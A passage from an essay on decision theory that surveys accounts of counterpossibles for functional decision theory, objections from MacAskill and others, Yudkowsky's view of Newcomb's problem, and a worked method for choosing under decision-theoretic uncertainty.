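Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, thinks the possible reading gives FDT's defenders the answers they want in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion problem and Death in Damascus. An agent needs the impossible reading only if she knows which function she uses and would stay certain of it whatever the function returned. Few people are in that position, but an AI system that can read its own code might be.

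The possible reading may have a problem, however. If the agent's function is just a fact about her, like her height, it is unclear why a prediction made before her birth would have been different if she had used a different function. FDT's defenders wanted its advice to be the same no matter when the predictor made the prediction, and on the possible reading they would still have to show that it is.

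For agents who do need the impossible reading, Kocurek lists several existing accounts, which include some that add impossible worlds to the possible ones and others that put mathematical facts into causal diagrams. He also answers Schwarz's worry that supposing something impossible makes an agent's probabilities incoherent. We can treat the agent as temporarily changing what she means by words such as "not". She can then suppose what she calls a contradiction, while the probabilities we use to describe her still obey the usual rules. But there are very many ways to reinterpret a word, and Kocurek has no complete theory of which ones she should consider. He suggests that no single account may be right for every purpose, and that AI systems might learn by trial and error which one serves them best.

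*Operationalizing FDT*, a post on the Alignment Forum that had appeared by March 2026, tries to spell out the calculation. In Parfit's hitchhiker, what the agent's function returns affects what the driver predicts, which affects whether she reaches town. In an ordinary causal diagram, an agent can't have observed anything that depends on her present act, because it lies in the future. The hitchhiker at the cash machine *has* observed something that depends on her function's output, namely that she is in town. So we have to decide whether she should keep this observation in mind when she supposes that her function returns "pay":

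- If she keeps it, paying only loses her $1,000, and she refuses.
- If she sets it aside, the driver's prediction varies with her function's output, and she pays.

The post's author chooses to have the agent set it aside, then proposes several ways to find out which mathematical facts depend on which. In one of them, roughly, two facts are related if a proof of one would help someone prove the other, and the pattern of these relations may reveal the direction of dependence, as statistical patterns sometimes do for causes. This method works even if the agent already knows the facts, whereas the others require her to return to a state in which she didn't know them. The author admits that the recipe still relies on intuition at one step, and takes no position on the smoking lesion problem, which FDT's defenders usually count as one of its successes.

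*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* offers another proposal, concluding that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal her conditional ones. That would make EDT's way of supposing correct. But EDT agents behave foolishly in a puzzle called Troll Bridge, and the post gives no worked-out way to avoid this.

*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026) considers a related repair, in which the agent asks what she would expect if she *learned* that her function returns "one box", and objects that this turns FDT into a version of EDT. Suppose a gene makes people likely to take both boxes, and the predictor looks only for the gene. Learning that her function returns "one box" would be evidence that she lacks the gene, so she would take one box. FDT's defenders don't want that result, because her choice has no effect on her genes.

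He also claims that without a solution FDT gives no recommendation in any case where the predictor isn't running an exact copy of the agent. A commenter shows that FDT can go slightly beyond exact copies. Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma against each other and are identical except that one is written in a programming language that swaps capital and small letters. The first program can prove that translating between the languages never changes what a program does, so it can infer that if it cooperates, the other will too.

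This works because one program is a disguised copy of the other. It doesn't show how to handle the case of an agent's brother, or of two successive versions of an AI model, another of the critic's examples. So the gap matters little in puzzles where the author stipulates a perfect simulation, but much more in situations people might actually meet, where whoever predicts them knows them only moderately well.

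### What a theory is for

Yudkowsky agrees that answers are easier to find than theories. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), he describes a common view that anyone can give a verbal argument for one-boxing, and that the hard part is finding a coherent theory that recommends one-boxing without giving absurd results elsewhere. He accepts the challenge and says he has worked out such a theory but writes too slowly to publish it.

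The smoking lesion problem shows why the challenge is reasonable. One verbal argument for one-boxing is that people who take one box end up better off. An equally good argument for not smoking is that people who don't smoke end up better off, but most people reject it. Anyone who accepts the first argument and rejects the second needs to explain the difference, and a general explanation would be at least part of a theory.

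But one passage in the essay helps the critic. Yudkowsky imagines a causal theorist who says that one-boxing makes sense only if the choice can affect the contents of the box. He answers that he doesn't need to believe it can, because he can "just… take only box B". If so, the person in front of the boxes can do the same without a theory.

An agent needs a theory when it can't consider each problem as it arises. Yudkowsky, who worked on AI systems that could rewrite themselves, noted that such a system might expect to face a problem like Newcomb's without knowing its exact form. Memorizing "take one box" wouldn't prepare it, because the problem might not involve boxes. It would need a general disposition that does well on such problems. Although a person can act on a hunch, a programmer has to write a rule that also covers problems nobody has thought of.

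This is a good reason to want a theory, but not to trust any particular one. Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT with a handful of puzzles in mind, and MacAskill later worked out what it implied about Bomb. A theory can give bad answers to new questions, and our judgement about the new case may be our only way to tell.

A theory can also reveal that someone's answers conflict. MacAskill describes a case like the one about the two-boxing professor, in which Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take both, and the predictor only looks up where people come from. He thinks FDT recommends two-boxing here and loses much of its appeal as a result, since the argument for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. Demski accepts that FDT agents might take both boxes in this case. Before anyone stated FDT, a one-boxer might not have noticed that she had to choose between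 two reasons for taking one box: that one-boxers tend to get rich, and that the prediction depends on how she decides.

The case is less damaging than it looks. If the agent knows that she is Scottish and that the predictor considers only nationality, she learns nothing new about the box from her choice, so even EDT recommends taking both boxes. The theories disagree only if she is unsure about the predictor's method or her nationality.

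MacAskill also worries about cases between a predictor who checks nationality and one who runs a simulation. If we gradually changed the first method into the second, FDT's advice would at some point switch from taking two boxes to taking one, and he finds it implausible that a tiny change could matter so much. One of FDT's defenders answers that any theory has such switches, just as someone choosing between two hotels may change her mind when one raises its price by a penny.

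But the two hotels are almost equally good when she switches, so the penny makes little difference to how well she does. If a prediction either depends on the agent's function or doesn't, a tiny change could take one-boxing from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to $979,000 better. The reply therefore works only if dependence comes in degrees, which Demski suggests it might. If a tenth of all Scots take both boxes because of a fairy tale they read as children, supposing that one of them chose differently could mean supposing that the whole tenth did, which would change the predictor's evidence only a little.

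### Scoring without agreed answers

The complaint that we need the right answers before we can score a theory is partly correct about FDT. *Operationalizing FDT* argues that if we want the hitchhiker to pay, we must have her set aside what she has observed. It also says that a decision theory should give the right answer for the right reason. Someone who builds a theory so that the hitchhiker pays can't then cite her payment as independent evidence for it.

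Greene's experiments don't have this problem, because we can work out payoffs without agreeing on what anyone should do. Yudkowsky likewise wants to see which agents leave with the most money before deciding what counts as reasonable. But as MacAskill objects, the two sides have to agree on a measure before they can agree on the scores.

In a passage from Joyce that Yudkowsky quotes, the dispute continues after the outcomes are known. Irene refused the psychologist's $1,000 and is rich, while Rachel accepted it and is not. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her. Rachel says she does, but that she is wishing for Irene's options, not endorsing Irene's choice. She says that, given the kind of person she was, $1,000 was the most she could have got.

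Yudkowsky replies that Irene had no special gene and no privileged way of thinking, so Rachel envies her only for what she chose. He thinks people shouldn't claim to be more rational than someone whose mere choices they envy. But Rachel can answer that Irene also had a million dollars in her account before she chose anything. So Rachel and Yudkowsky still disagree about whether the deposit was part of Irene's circumstances or a result of how she decides.

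Scoring decision procedures by their payoffs reduces the disagreement but doesn't end it. Someone who relies on payoffs has to defend one judgement about how to measure success, instead of a separate verdict on each case. She also has to accept whatever follows from that judgement, including results she dislikes.

The lack of a procedure that is best everywhere doesn't have to stop us from acting. We can find out that one procedure does better than another on the problems we care about, and use it, without knowing whether a third would do better still. Yudkowsky doesn't expect the search to reach a point where it is safe from revision. He says we would have to give up even Bayesian probability theory if the decisions it led to systematically earned less than those of some alternative.

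### Choosing before the theory is settled

Philosophers call her predicament *decision-theoretic uncertainty*. The reading list in the EA Forum's *Decision-theoretic uncertainty* includes Nozick's *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), MacAskill's *Smokers, Psychos, and Decision-Theoretic Uncertainty* (2016) and *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), by MacAskill and several colleagues. In one simple approach, the agent treats the theories like rival hypotheses and gives each a probability. She then works out how much better one option is than the other according to each theory, and weights these differences by the probabilities.

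Suppose she is 90% confident in CDT and 10% confident in EDT, and the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time.

- According to CDT, two-boxing is better by $1,000. Weighted by her confidence, this counts for 0.9 × 1,000 = 900.
- According to EDT, one-boxing is better by $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000. This counts for 0.1 × 979,000 = 97,900.

She should take one box, although she thinks CDT is probably true. Her choice is a wager on the less likely theory, made because more is at stake if that theory is right. If c is her confidence in EDT, she should take one box whenever c × 979,000 > (1 − c) × 1,000, that is, whenever c > 1/980.

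The method also gives answers in other puzzles. Suppose that at the cash machine she is 99% confident that either CDT or EDT is true and 1% confident in FDT. According to CDT and EDT, keeping the money is better by $1,000, which counts for 990 when weighted by her confidence. According to FDT, paying is better by $979,010, which counts for about 9,790, so she pays. In Bomb, suppose she is 90% confident in FDT and 10% confident that either CDT or EDT is true, and she regards burning to death as equivalent to losing $1,000,000. According to FDT, taking Left is better by about $100, which counts for 90. According to CDT and EDT, taking Right is better by $999,900, which counts for 99,990, so she takes Right. Following CDT, EDT or FDT alone would not lead her to make all three of these choices.

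All of this assumes that we can compare the stakes across theories, so that a dollar of expected utility counts the same under CDT and EDT. If we instead treated the stakes as equal under every theory, she would follow the theory she found most probable and take both boxes. A common scale has some justification here, because the theories assign the same value to each outcome and differ only in how they calculate an option's prospects. A causal theorist may still object that EDT's $979,000 measures good news rather than a benefit, and that good news should carry no weight, but someone who was sure of that would not have given EDT a 10% chance.

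Another worry is that an improbable theory can determine the choice. By this method, someone who is 99.8% sure of CDT should still take one box, since 0.998 × 1,000 = 998 is less than 0.002 × 979,000 = 1,958. She may also doubt whether weighting theories by their probabilities is the right way to handle uncertainty, and she can't settle that doubt by applying the same method.

The method also needs figures from each theory, so it can't fully replace developing them. Suppose the predictor knows the agent only slightly, and the agent can't tell whether the prediction depends on her decision function in FDT's sense. She might estimate a 30% chance that it does. According to FDT, one-boxing would then be better by 0.3 × 979,000 − 0.7 × 1,000 = $293,000, and she could weight this figure like any other. But if MacAskill is right that nothing determines whether two processes run the same algorithm,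 there is no fact about whether the prediction depends on her decision function in the sense her 30% estimate assumes.
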